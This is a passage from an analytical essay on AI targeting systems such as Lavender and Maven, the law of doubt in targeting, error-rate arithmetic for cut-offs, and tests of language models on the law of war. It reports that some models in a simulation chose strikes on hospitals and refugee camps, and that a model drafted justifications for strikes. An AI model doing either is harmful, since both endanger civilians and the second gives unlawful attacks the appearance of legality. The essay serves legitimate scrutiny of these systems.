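*'Lavender'* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, gives the most detailed public account of such a system. Its sources are six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI systems during the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said that the system, Lavender, analysed information on most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A high rating made a person a potential target. Four of the officers said that at one stage early in the war the list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 men.

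The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), based on the same testimony, describes how the army came to trust the list. In the first weeks of the war, Unit 8200, the signals-intelligence unit that built Lavender, cross-checked a random sample of its results and concluded that 90 percent were accurate. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender to recommend targets. The 10 percent error rate quoted in later articles comes from this finding, which is the unit's own, as its officers recalled it, without an independent audit. Abraham puts the sample at several hundred names, which intelligence staff checked by hand. If they checked against the army's existing files, the figure measures agreement with the army's idea of a member, and a civilian misjudged by both the files and the software would count as a correct identification.

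An officer then reviewed each name. One told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), officers mostly used the time to check that the person was male, and nobody required them to study the raw intelligence. They assumed a woman on the list was a mistake because the armed groups had no known female operatives.

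Wolf would call this check a human-applied feature, one that a person adds after the software has finished. The only error it can catch is the flagging of a woman. A male baker or paramedic with a high score would pass every time. Wolf also describes a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at some of the underlying data and asks whether the result makes sense. This test could catch the baker, but it takes time, and the reviewer must be able to access and understand the data.

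According to The Conversation's summary of the investigation, a program called "Where's Daddy?" then tracked people on the list and alerted officers when one of them reached home, often a family home. Wolf points out that outsiders don't know what sensors it used, or whether it confirmed people's identities as well as locating them. If it tracked phones, it took a phone's location to be its owner's, so a man who had lent his phone to his brother would seem to be wherever his brother was.

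Face recognition links a location to a particular person, but it makes mistakes too, especially in poor light or at bad angles. Andersin reports whistleblowers' claims that biometric systems in Gaza wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants, which led to arrests and interrogations. Even a correct match only identifies the man, and can't show whether he has left the group or is too badly wounded to fight.

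### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives of armed groups in Gaza. It says the database is not a list of people eligible for attack, and that analysts may not identify someone as a target solely because he appears in it. It describes Habsora as a tool that combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects for an analyst to study. The analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF argues that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

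Both sides agree that a person approved each target and that Lavender helped analysts find names. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, a 2024 article on the legal blog Opinio Juris, Elliott suggests that much of the remaining disagreement arises because the army describes how it designed the tools and what its procedures require, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. If so, both could be honest. Elliott also notes that the army has not explicitly denied the 20-second reviews.

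In 2024 the army told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". A rating from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that someone is a militant would be such a prediction. Either the ratings did not exist as the officers described them, or the army has a narrower idea of prediction than most people do. The October 2026 text doesn't mention ratings or give figures for error rates or review times.

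Elliott tries to test the accounts with the army's published figures. About 100 hours into the air campaign, the Israeli Air Force had struck 3,600 targets, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on shift and thinks they could not have reviewed targets diligently at that rate. Ten lawyers sharing 36 files an hour would have had nearly 17 minutes for each, which is quick but much longer than 20 seconds. The staff had also probably validated some of the targets before the war. The strike rate is therefore a weak reason to doubt the quality of review, and it doesn't show how analysts handled Lavender's names.

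Cox, a former military lawyer, replied under the article that armies don't need a lawyer for every file, and that the whole case rests on unnamed sources who may be biased or poorly informed. The second point is fair, since six people can't speak for an entire intelligence service. But they described their own work, in some cases to their own discredit, and a written procedure is no better evidence of what tired analysts did in October 2023. The army's records of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers rejected would settle much of this dispute.

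Wolf uses the reports only as an illustration and does not assume they are accurate. But Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed by the German site netzpolitik.org in *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), conclude from their analysis that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

### What an image can establish

Objects are easier in one respect, because the shape of many weapons shows their nature. If image-recognition software correctly labels the truck beside the warehouse a launcher, it has come close to detecting the feature that determines the truck's legal status. But the label doesn't show whether the launcher is a wreck or a decoy, or whether destroying it now would bring a military advantage.

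The other grounds in the treaty definition are harder to identify from images. A school can look the same from above whether or not soldiers are sleeping in it, and an image of a power station doesn't show who receives the electricity. Other sources, such as intercepted messages, might reveal these things. Systems like Maven and Habsora combine several sources, but the result is only as reliable as the inference that links them.

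Elliott's account of Habsora, which he calls Gospel, shows how such a link can mislead. If many reports about a militant mention the same address, a program that aggregates them will suggest that address for review. It may well be his family's home. The militant may be a lawful target, but the building doesn't contribute to military action merely because he sleeps there. The army's statement refers to objects with "greater potential of a military affiliation", and affiliation is looser than anything in the treaty's definition. According to the army, the analyst determines whether the object meets that definition.

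Habsora can also suggest many more targets than people could. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day during the May 2021 operation. The figure is a count of proposals and doesn't show how many were correct.

Few accuracy figures for image recognition have been published, and they are old. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the result, attributed it to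 the wrong training data.

Maven may well do better now, as computer vision has improved since 2024. But Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on its performance in the Iran war, and Military Times was still relying on the 2024 data in March. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between overlooking a launcher and labeling a crane as a launcher. The difference matters to civilians because only the second error puts the crane's driver in danger.

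Camouflage also lowers detection rates. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are hidden. He thinks it works better against targets in the open. Iran's fixed installations may be in the open, but a building's use can change while its outline stays the same.

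### Could software make the legal finding?

So far the software has sorted people and objects into classes that humans had already found lawful to attack. It might also help decide which classes or particular targets are lawful to attack. When Wolf wrote in November 2025, there were few concrete signs that states intended to use it this way.

By the following March, news outlets had reported something close to it. Military Times reported that Claude, then still part of Maven, drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder cites a report in The Guardian that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Neither article includes an example of such a text or explains what military lawyers did with it.

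A draft could help a lawyer by listing the facts the file relies on and pointing out that nobody has checked a nearby clinic, while leaving the decision to the lawyer. But a language model asked to justify a strike, rather than to assess whether it is lawful, can write a fluent justification even when the strike is unlawful. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombing in Gaza the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. This is a critic's interpretation of Israel's conduct and not evidence about Maven, but machine-written justifications would make it easier to create such an appearance.

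Vestner (2024), a Swiss scholar and reserve military legal adviser, makes the most developed argument in favour of software in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*. The argument starts from the vagueness of the present rules, which leave much to the judgement of a "reasonable commander", even though two reasonable commanders can disagree. Software needs explicit parameters, so a state that uses it must spell out what counts as a definite military advantage or a direct part in hostilities. Vestner expects the standard to move towards levels of statistical certainty fixed in advance, and people to reason the same way even when they decide without a machine.

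Vestner examines the legal tests one by one. Simulations could quantify military advantage by forecasting how far an attack would reduce the enemy's forces. States could define in advance which kinds of behaviour count as civilians joining the fighting. Vestner thinks two of the ICRC's three criteria for this, the threshold of harm and direct causation, can be observed objectively. To identify wounded soldiers, software could look for signs that someone needs medical help and has stopped fighting.

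This argument has some merit, because an explicit rule can be inspected in a way that a commander's unspoken sense of what is reasonable mostly can't. One Israeli officer told Abraham that he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost friends two days earlier, and anger does distort judgement.

An explicit rule can still be wrong. People choose its parameters and can change them quickly under pressure, as the shifting definition of a Hamas operative shows. Vestner concedes that intent is hard to observe, and expects that software will mostly ignore it or infer it from behaviour. Such software could misapply the ICRC's third criterion, belligerent nexus, and treat refugees who are blocking a road as targets. Vestner compares the approach to "signature strikes", in which attackers kill people whose behaviour fits a profile without knowing who they are.

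Andersin objects that statistical outputs can't replace the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires, and that people who see statistics often mistake correlation for causation. The same mistake could affect the test of direct participation. If a man often phones known bomb-makers, that correlation doesn't show whether he helps them plant bombs or sells them bread.

### Tests of language models on targeting law

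*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tests how language models handle these rules. It reports 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, six copies of one model played six nations over 14 turns and chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp.

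All three models chose civilian targets at least once in some runs: LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 percent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes a run and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The six nations together could take 252 actions in a run, so even LLaMA-3.1's average is under 1.5 percent of the possible choices, but a low rate would do little to excuse an army that deliberately bombed a refugee camp even once. The average expected civilian toll of a strike on a dual-use or civilian target, on a scale that Drinkall derived from past attacks, rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

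Drinkall acknowledges that a list on which half the actions are strikes may encourage aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. The study also measured which actions the models chose in the role of a nation at war, without testing whether they could judge if a strike was lawful. A model that attacked a hospital might still have been able to identify it as protected.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to the legal question. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names and places, and included problems such as human shields, dual-use infrastructure and military sites beside protected ones. They asked nine models to recommend a course of action for each scenario. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for compliance, and three language models applied them by majority vote.

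In tests run in January and February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0 percent of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0 percent. Three large models with downloadable weights scored between 75.6 and 82.2 percent. Three models small enough to run on a laptop, as a unit near the front might need, scored between 31.0 and 38.5 percent, and sometimes recommended strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. When the researchers compressed the smallest Llama model to make it faster, its score fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 percent.

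Models that mentioned the relevant rule usually obeyed it, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because the model didn't notice the rule. Refusals were a poor measure of how well a model could apply the law. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario that took place in the former Soviet Union, although the violence there was comparable.

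The gap between large and small models is too wide to be an artifact of the scoring. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the three judges were among the nine models tested and finished first, second and fourth. The checklists also treat contested law as settled. Dinstein and a US Navy lawyer would write different checklists for a tanker full of export crude, and a model could get full marks on either while failing the other. Newer models probably score higher, but *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, August 2026), a pilot study in the related field of human rights law, found overall scores of only 0.34 to 0.58 out of 1, and as low as 0.025 on single tasks.

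All these tests give the model its facts in writing, but the facts in a real file are often unreliable. A language model that knows Article 52(2) perfectly will still give the wrong answer if the file lists a school as a barracks.

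## Doubt, confidence scores and the choice of a cut-off

Attackers often have to act on files that are incomplete or wrong, and Additional Protocol I has rules for doubt. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using a home, school, place of worship or other normally civilian object for military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective.

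None of these articles specifies how much doubt is enough to rule out an attack. Read literally, Article 50(1) would protect anyone about whom an attacker had the slightest doubt, but Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that states have never fought that way. The delegates who drafted the treaty in the 1970s left the question open. They rejected a proposal from Belgium and the United Kingdom to treat people as civilians until there were reasonable grounds for supposing they were about to commit a hostile act. The United Kingdom later took the position that only "substantial doubt" counts, and that even this does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The ICRC calls for a careful assessment of each situation and says that nobody may automatically attack anyone who "might appear dubious". Schmitt and Schauss find general agreement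 that, at a minimum, an attack can't rest on speculation.

Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, explain in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the rule for objects covers only doubt about an object's present use and excludes means of transport and communications facilities. The truck beside the warehouse would therefore not be presumed civilian, but the attacker would still have to verify that it was a launcher.

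### The American position before and after July 2023

From 2015, the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the department argued that such a presumption might require more certainty than is possible in war, and might encourage defenders to mix their fighters with civilians. Critics in Congress and academia said the department had misread the law.

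The July 2023 edition reverses the position, requiring commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders may still attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they honestly believe the target is lawful, use professional judgement and take feasible precautions, such as checking how reliable the intelligence is and reviewing old target approvals at reasonable intervals. The manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof", but it excludes speculation, for example about a man when the attacker knows only that he is of military age.

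Lavender's reviewers reportedly checked only that a person was male. Under the American manual, which does not bind Israel, that fact alone could never justify an attack, so the case against each man on the list would have rested on his score.

Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, doubts that the revision changed much, because both editions seem to require the same evidence to justify an attack. An unknown person now counts as a civilian until the information indicates otherwise, whereas previously there was no presumption either way. Voss mentions the argument that this presumption could affect how commanders weigh their doubts.

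Nasu and Watts think the revision goes too far, because the treaty protects people in cases of doubt while the American presumption applies from the outset. They worry that soldiers will hesitate in combat. Charles Dunlap argues in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (Duke University, 2023) that the change could endanger civilians as well as troops. A military lawyer writing in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns* objects to having to tell a commander to presume that a target is a civilian when the lawyer can't say how much certainty would overcome the presumption. This is a real gap, but the 2016 edition didn't specify a degree of certainty either. It required good faith and ruled out speculation.

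The Pentagon does not appear to have rewritten these passages since 2023, but much around them has changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without publishing it. The document envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The department told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams meant to limit harm to civilians. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that he dismantled the department's wider civilian-protection programme, though a spokesperson said the department was still committed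 to that work. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports looser rules on who can be a target. A standard that relies on a commander's good faith and professional judgement offers less protection when fewer people can challenge that judgement.

### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

American and Israeli forces say they require "reasonable certainty" that a target is lawful. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff use the phrase to define positive identification, and Israel said it applied the same standard to people and objects in Gaza in 2014. Neither country has attached a percentage to the phrase. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* describes a sliding scale. A headquarters that has days to study the intelligence, and several chances to strike without risk to its own people, may need something close to proof beyond reasonable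 doubt, while soldiers who must decide in seconds need much less.

"Near certainty" began as American policy in 2013, when the Obama administration required near certainty in counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. Donald Trump's first administration reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty but still required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Just Security argues that the law itself may require near certainty when a commander has the time and intelligence to reach it.

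The requirement about presence tests whether the man in the house is the man on the list. It doesn't specify how sure anyone must be that he belongs on the list, which is what a tool like Lavender reportedly scores. The Obama administration left that standard to lower-level military rules.

### Why one percentage does not fit every attack

Schmitt and Schauss argue that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality, which an attack must satisfy to be lawful:

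value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The probability of achieving the effect is the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, multiplied by the chance that the weapon will kill or damage it and by how far this would produce the effect the attacker wants. For example, killing an insurgent leader achieves little if a capable deputy takes over the next day. The unintended harm here is hitting a civilian mistaken for a target; harm to bystanders falls under the separate rule of proportionality. The probability of this harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the weapon works.

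When the target is a person, the weapon is usually as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter, so the chance of killing cancels out. If the death would fully achieve the desired effect, the odds that the person is a fighter must exceed the value of the harm divided by the value of the effect. Suppose a planner gives killing an enemy commander four times the weight of mistakenly killing a civilian. The attack then passes if the chance that the man is the commander is above 20 percent. For a junior fighter whose death has a quarter of the weight of a civilian's, the chance must be above 80 percent.

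Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula mechanically, since nobody can measure such values, and they do not propose these numbers or any others. But the example shows a problem with their approach, which is that a sufficiently valuable target could justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian. Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose work they discuss, sets a minimum that prevents this. He requires evidence that clearly favours the person being a lawful target, and more certainty still as the target's military value falls. Haque's minimum is easier to reconcile with Article 50(1), since an attacker who thinks a man is probably a civilian would seem to have the doubt that protects him.

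The scholar Geoffrey Corn borrows levels of proof from American search law. He would accept reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional war, but would require something like clear and convincing evidence for unconventional targets far from the fighting.

On all these views, the certainty an attacker needs depends on the target and the situation. A tool that flags everyone above a single score applies the same standard to a commander and a courier, unless its users set different cut-offs.

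### Two cut-offs for a million people

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool scores all 1,000,000 people in a territory, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group and 970,000 are civilians. For simplicity, assume that every member of the group is a lawful target. The tool's users can choose a high or a lower cut-off.

| | High cut-off | Lower cut-off | Added by lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
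| Members flagged | 27,000 | 28,500 | 1,500 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,700 | 29,100 | 19,400 |
| Total flagged | 36,700 | 57,600 | 20,900 |
| Share of flagged people who are civilians | 26% | 51% | 93% |

At the high cut-off, the tool finds nine in ten members, wrongly flags one civilian in a hundred, and classifies 98.7 percent of the population correctly. A supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures, yet more than a quarter of the people on the list are civilians. This is because there are about 32 civilians for every member, so even a small error rate among civilians puts many of them on the list.

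People often confuse the share of civilians who are flagged, 1 percent here, with the share of flagged people who are civilians, which is 26 percent. Even careful writing can confuse them. Wolf first defines the rate of false positives as the rate at which non-targets are classified as targets. In a later example, 99 percent of the people who fully match a profile are targets, and Wolf gives the "rate of false positives" as 1 in 100, which is a share of the flagged people. An army that reports a 1 percent error rate should say which share it measured.

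The same tool can produce a much worse list in a population with fewer members. If only 3,000 people in a million were members, and the tool still found 90 percent of them and flagged 1 percent of civilians, the list would hold 2,700 members and 9,970 civilians. Nearly four in five people on the list would be civilians.

Lowering the cut-off adds 1,500 members and 19,400 civilians to the list, or nearly 13 civilians for each extra member, so a newly added name has a 7 percent chance of being correct. The longer list as a whole is still about half right because the high scorers who were already on it raise the average. A commander who hears only the average might think that every name on the list has an even chance of being correct.

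A reviewer who catches half of the tool's errors and never rejects a real member would improve the list. But at the high cut-off, 4,850 civilians would still be approved along with 27,000 members, so 15 percent of the people approved would be civilians.

At the lower cut-off, the same reviewer would approve 14,550 civilians and 28,500 members. Civilians would make up 34 percent of the approved people, a higher share than at the high cut-off with no reviewer. To get back to 15 percent, the reviewer would have to catch about 82 percent of the errors instead of half, while reading 20,900 more files. Real reviewers also reject some true members, as Wolf notes, and how many errors they catch has to be measured by experiment.

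### What a score of 80 means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. About 80 in every 100 people with a calibrated score of 80 are members. To check calibration, an army would take a sample of people whose status it had established by other means, group them by score and count the members in each group.

Without such a check, a score of 80 means only that the person ranked above someone with 79. If the two cut-offs in the example are scores of 80 and 70, the people added by lowering the cut-off scored between 70 and 79, but only 7 percent of them are members. The tool could still be good at ranking people, since members are far more common above 80 than below it, but its scores would not be probabilities. The US Air Force system had the same fault, as it reported 90 percent confidence but was right about a quarter of the time.

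The reports about Lavender do not make clear what its ratings mean. Wolf treats a rating as the probability that a resident is an operative, but also suggests that a rating of 100 may have meant that the person showed every trait in the profile. These readings can differ widely, since in Wolf's ten-trait example, identifying someone with all ten traits as an operative would still be wrong one time in ten.

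A tool can also lose its calibration. If an army calibrates a tool in a district where 3 percent of people are members and then uses it where 0.3 percent are, the same score will usually correspond to a much lower chance of membership. War makes such shifts likely, because people flee and fighters die or desert. Checking who in a sample is a member also becomes harder when the people who could confirm it are dead or displaced.

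### Lavender's cut-off

Wolf cites Abraham's investigation and a December 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin for the claim that Lavender had a defined threshold. Abraham also reported that the threshold changed. One intelligence officer told him that on days without enough targets above the usual rating, the army attacked targets with lower ratings, and that commanders shouted at the officers to bring them more targets. The officer said the number of potential targets kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative. Abraham does not give the ratings used or say who ordered the changes, and the IDF rejects much of his account.

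The officers described two ways of lengthening the list. When the army used a wider definition of an operative, so that police officers could count, it changed the class of people it treated as lawful targets. Lawyers can debate such a definition openly. Lowering the cut-off keeps the definition the same but means accepting more doubt about whether each person meets it, a change that is much harder for outsiders to notice.

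If the officer's account is right, the reason for lowering the cut-off matters legally. Schmitt and Schauss would let an attacker accept more doubt about a more valuable target. A shortage of names does not make any particular man more valuable or strengthen the evidence against him.

The finding that 90 percent of a sample of Lavender's results were accurate, even if correct, applied only to the cut-off in force when the army drew the sample. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 wrong names. If the army later lowered the cut-off, the people it added would probably have included a higher share of civilians, and the army could not have estimated that share from the old sample.

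### A legal judgement made once for thousands of people

Wolf argues that choosing a cut-off is itself a precaution in attack, even though it happens long before an analyst opens a file. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia also thought that the duty to take precautions starts early. It wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence about targets and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify them.

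But the duty extends only to what is feasible, and Wolf accepts that states may take military disadvantages into account. A higher cut-off spares civilians but misses more fighters. In Wolf's example of the profile that is right 99 percent of the time, only half of the actual targets match it fully, so an army that required a full match would miss the other half. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage, and expects the commander to quantify both.

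In the invented territory, going back to the high cut-off would remove 19,400 civilians and 1,500 members from the list. Unless those members were exceptionally important, or later checks reliably removed almost all of the civilians, it is hard to see how an army could call the higher cut-off infeasible. But a commander can compare the cut-offs this way only if someone has measured the errors at both, so Wolf lists establishing the error rate as a separate precaution. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, Wolf thinks that using the tool may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which no loss of military advantage can excuse.

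The main objection to setting a cut-off in advance is that the law requires a judgement about each person. Article 50(1) protects "that person", so the doubt that matters is about the individual. Voss argues that acceptable levels of doubt can't be set before an operation because they depend so heavily on the circumstances. Whoever sets the cut-off doesn't know that a baker with an unusual phone history will later score above it, or that there will be plenty of time to investigate him.

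Armies have long made some targeting decisions for whole groups. Wolf points to rules of engagement that declare the members of an armed group hostile, after which soldiers may attack any member they have positively identified. The soldier still has to decide whether a particular person is a member, and a cut-off can replace part of that decision.

How far it does so depends on what happens after the tool flags someone. If analysts follow the procedure the IDF describes and look for independent evidence, the cut-off mostly affects how they spend their time, and a low one may do little harm beyond wasting it. If reviews were as brief as the officers told Abraham, the cut-off would have determined how much doubt was acceptable for nearly every man on the list. There would then be a strong case for counting the person who set it among "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whether that person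 was a commander, an intelligence officer or an engineer.

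## Choosing among ranked strike options

Once an analyst has confirmed a target and an officer has entered it into the workflow, someone has to decide whether and how to strike it. Staffs have always prepared options for this decision. Defense One (2026), citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, reports that a commander first asks for options, and a "weaponeer" then matches targets with the available munitions. Maven can now do much of that matching.

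### What the officer sees

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated Maven at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an automatic transcript and summary of the talk, targets appear on a board with columns for "deliberate", "dynamic", "in execution" and "complete". A program called the AI asset tasking recommender ranks the available aircraft and other assets by four configurable criteria: how well an asset's missiles suit the target, how soon it can get there, its fuel and its munitions. The top match in the demonstration was an asset labelled STRYKER1, 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target.

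Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds the locations of friendly and partner forces to these factors, and Klare reports that a course of action can also include the direction of attack. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026) reconstructs the interface from product demonstrations and training material. According to the essay, once the officer selects an option, Maven either sends the package to another officer for approval or moves it to execution, depending on who is using the system.

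None of these accounts lists expected civilian harm among the ranking criteria, though Maven's users may still consider it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* includes collateral damage estimates among the targeting tasks that AI tools now help with. Palantir's brochure for its targeting software, *Target Workbench* (2023), describes a link to the no-strike list, warnings about ageing intelligence, extra approvals for sensitive targets and a log of every change to a file. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official said that Stanley's demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" that didn't cover everything Maven does, and that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. Still, an officer who used the ranking as Stanley showed it would have to look elsewhere for the forecast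 of civilian deaths.

### Five kinds of choice

When armed forces say that a human decides, they could mean several things. In the narrowest sense, the person approves or refuses a single proposal. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, describes Palantir software that can connect sensor to weapon once an operator approves the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet. A Palantir representative described a message that goes straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot only has to release the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence work, said that the military decides how far to automate, within legal bounds. Someone given only one proposal to approve or refuse can stop a bad strike but can't tell whether a better one was available.

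A ranked list, as in the Maven demonstration, lets the officer compare options. The officer may notice, for example, that the second aircraft is slower but carries a smaller bomb. However, the officer can choose only from the options on the list.

Someone also has to set the ranking criteria. The officer on duty might do it, or a unit might set them before an operation. Criteria set in advance apply to every later strike, as a cut-off does.

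A commander can also ask for other options, but must first suspect that something is missing, and the staff need time to look for it. In the process Joshi describes, the commander makes a request before anyone draws up a list. If software produces a list as soon as a target enters the workflow, the commander receives options before requesting any.

The commander can also decline to strike. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that Army leaders hope Maven will help firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Sandboxx presents the figure as Maven's current ability to nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour for strikes. A unit that measured its performance by nominations would get no credit for dismissing targets.

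Houston Cantwell, a retired US brigadier general, described such a refusal in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16s escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions at the edge of a town. The rules allowed him to drop 500-pound bombs on the buildings the fire was coming from, but he expected the bombs to destroy neighbouring buildings too. He also saw that no vehicles were exploding and nobody was being killed. He and his wingman held back, and 15 minutes later an AC-130 gunship arrived and destroyed the firing positions. Ranking the two F-16s by speed, fuel or bomb load would not have led to that result.

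### Three ways to hit a truck

Suppose the analyst has confirmed that the truck beside the warehouse is a missile launcher. It is 4:40 p.m., and the people working in the warehouse finish their shift at five. The analyst thinks the launcher will probably stay for at least half an hour. The software ranks three options by speed. The figures below are invented, and the last row doesn't appear on the officer's screen.

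| Rank | Option | Time to strike | Chance of destroying the launcher | Civilian deaths, average forecast | Civilian deaths, likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jet with a 500-pound bomb | 4 minutes | 90% | 7 | 2–15 |
| 2 | Rocket artillery | 7 minutes | 80% | 5 | 1–12 |
| 3 | Drone with a small missile | 11 minutes | 85% | 1 | 0–4 |
| Not shown | Wait for the shift to end, then use the drone | 25 minutes | 70% | 0.2 | 0–2 |

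Article 57(2)(a)(ii) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and tactics, "with a view to avoiding, and in any event to minimizing" civilian harm. The drone is more likely than the rockets to succeed and would kill fewer civilians, so the only reason to prefer the rockets is that they arrive four minutes sooner. The comparison with the jet is closer, because in 100 such attacks the jet would destroy five more launchers than the drone. It would also kill about 600 more civilians, or 120 for each extra launcher. Unless the seven minutes matter, it is hard to see how the commander could call the drone infeasible.

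If the crew will fire at a city in six minutes, the drone will arrive too late and only the jet can stop the launch. The commander then has to decide whether seven expected deaths are excessive in relation to the advantage of stopping it.

That is the rule of proportionality, and it applies separately from the duty to minimise harm. If the launcher isn't about to fire, a commander might reasonably conclude that seven deaths would not be excessive, but the jet strike could still be unlawful because the drone would have achieved nearly the same result with less harm to civilians. A commander who asks only whether the top option is proportionate has applied only part of the legal test.

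Waiting is a harder case. For every 100 launchers, waiting would let 15 more escape than using the drone at once, but it would spare about 80 civilians, or roughly five for each additional launcher that escapes. A launcher that escapes may later kill more than five people, or it may never fire again. Careful commanders could disagree about whether to wait, and the law probably allows either choice. But a commander who sees only the three ranked options may never consider waiting. Cantwell's case is similar. He believed bombing would have been lawful, but if he knew that a gunship was on its way and that the convoy was in little danger, the duty to take feasible precautions arguably required him to wait.

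Article 57(3) concerns the choice of target. As the ICRC summarises it, when a choice is possible, the attacker must select the objective that causes the least danger to civilians. The treaty limits this to objectives that offer a similar military advantage. Suppose the launcher can't fire tonight without a reload vehicle that is standing in an empty field two kilometres away. Destroying that vehicle might achieve the same purpose with almost no risk to civilians. A list of ways to hit the launcher wouldn't include it, because the software started from the target and not from the purpose of the attack. (The ICRC treats this rule as customary law, which the United States has disputed.)

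Facts can also change after the officer has chosen. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a bus full of passengers stops beside the launcher at 4:48, a drone crew watching the target can hold fire, and after launch it may still have a few seconds to steer the missile away. The rockets would have landed at 4:47 and can't be recalled after launch. Being able to stop an attack late can protect civilians, but a ranking by time to strike places the drone lower because it is slower and gives it no credit for this ability.

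### How the list steers the choice

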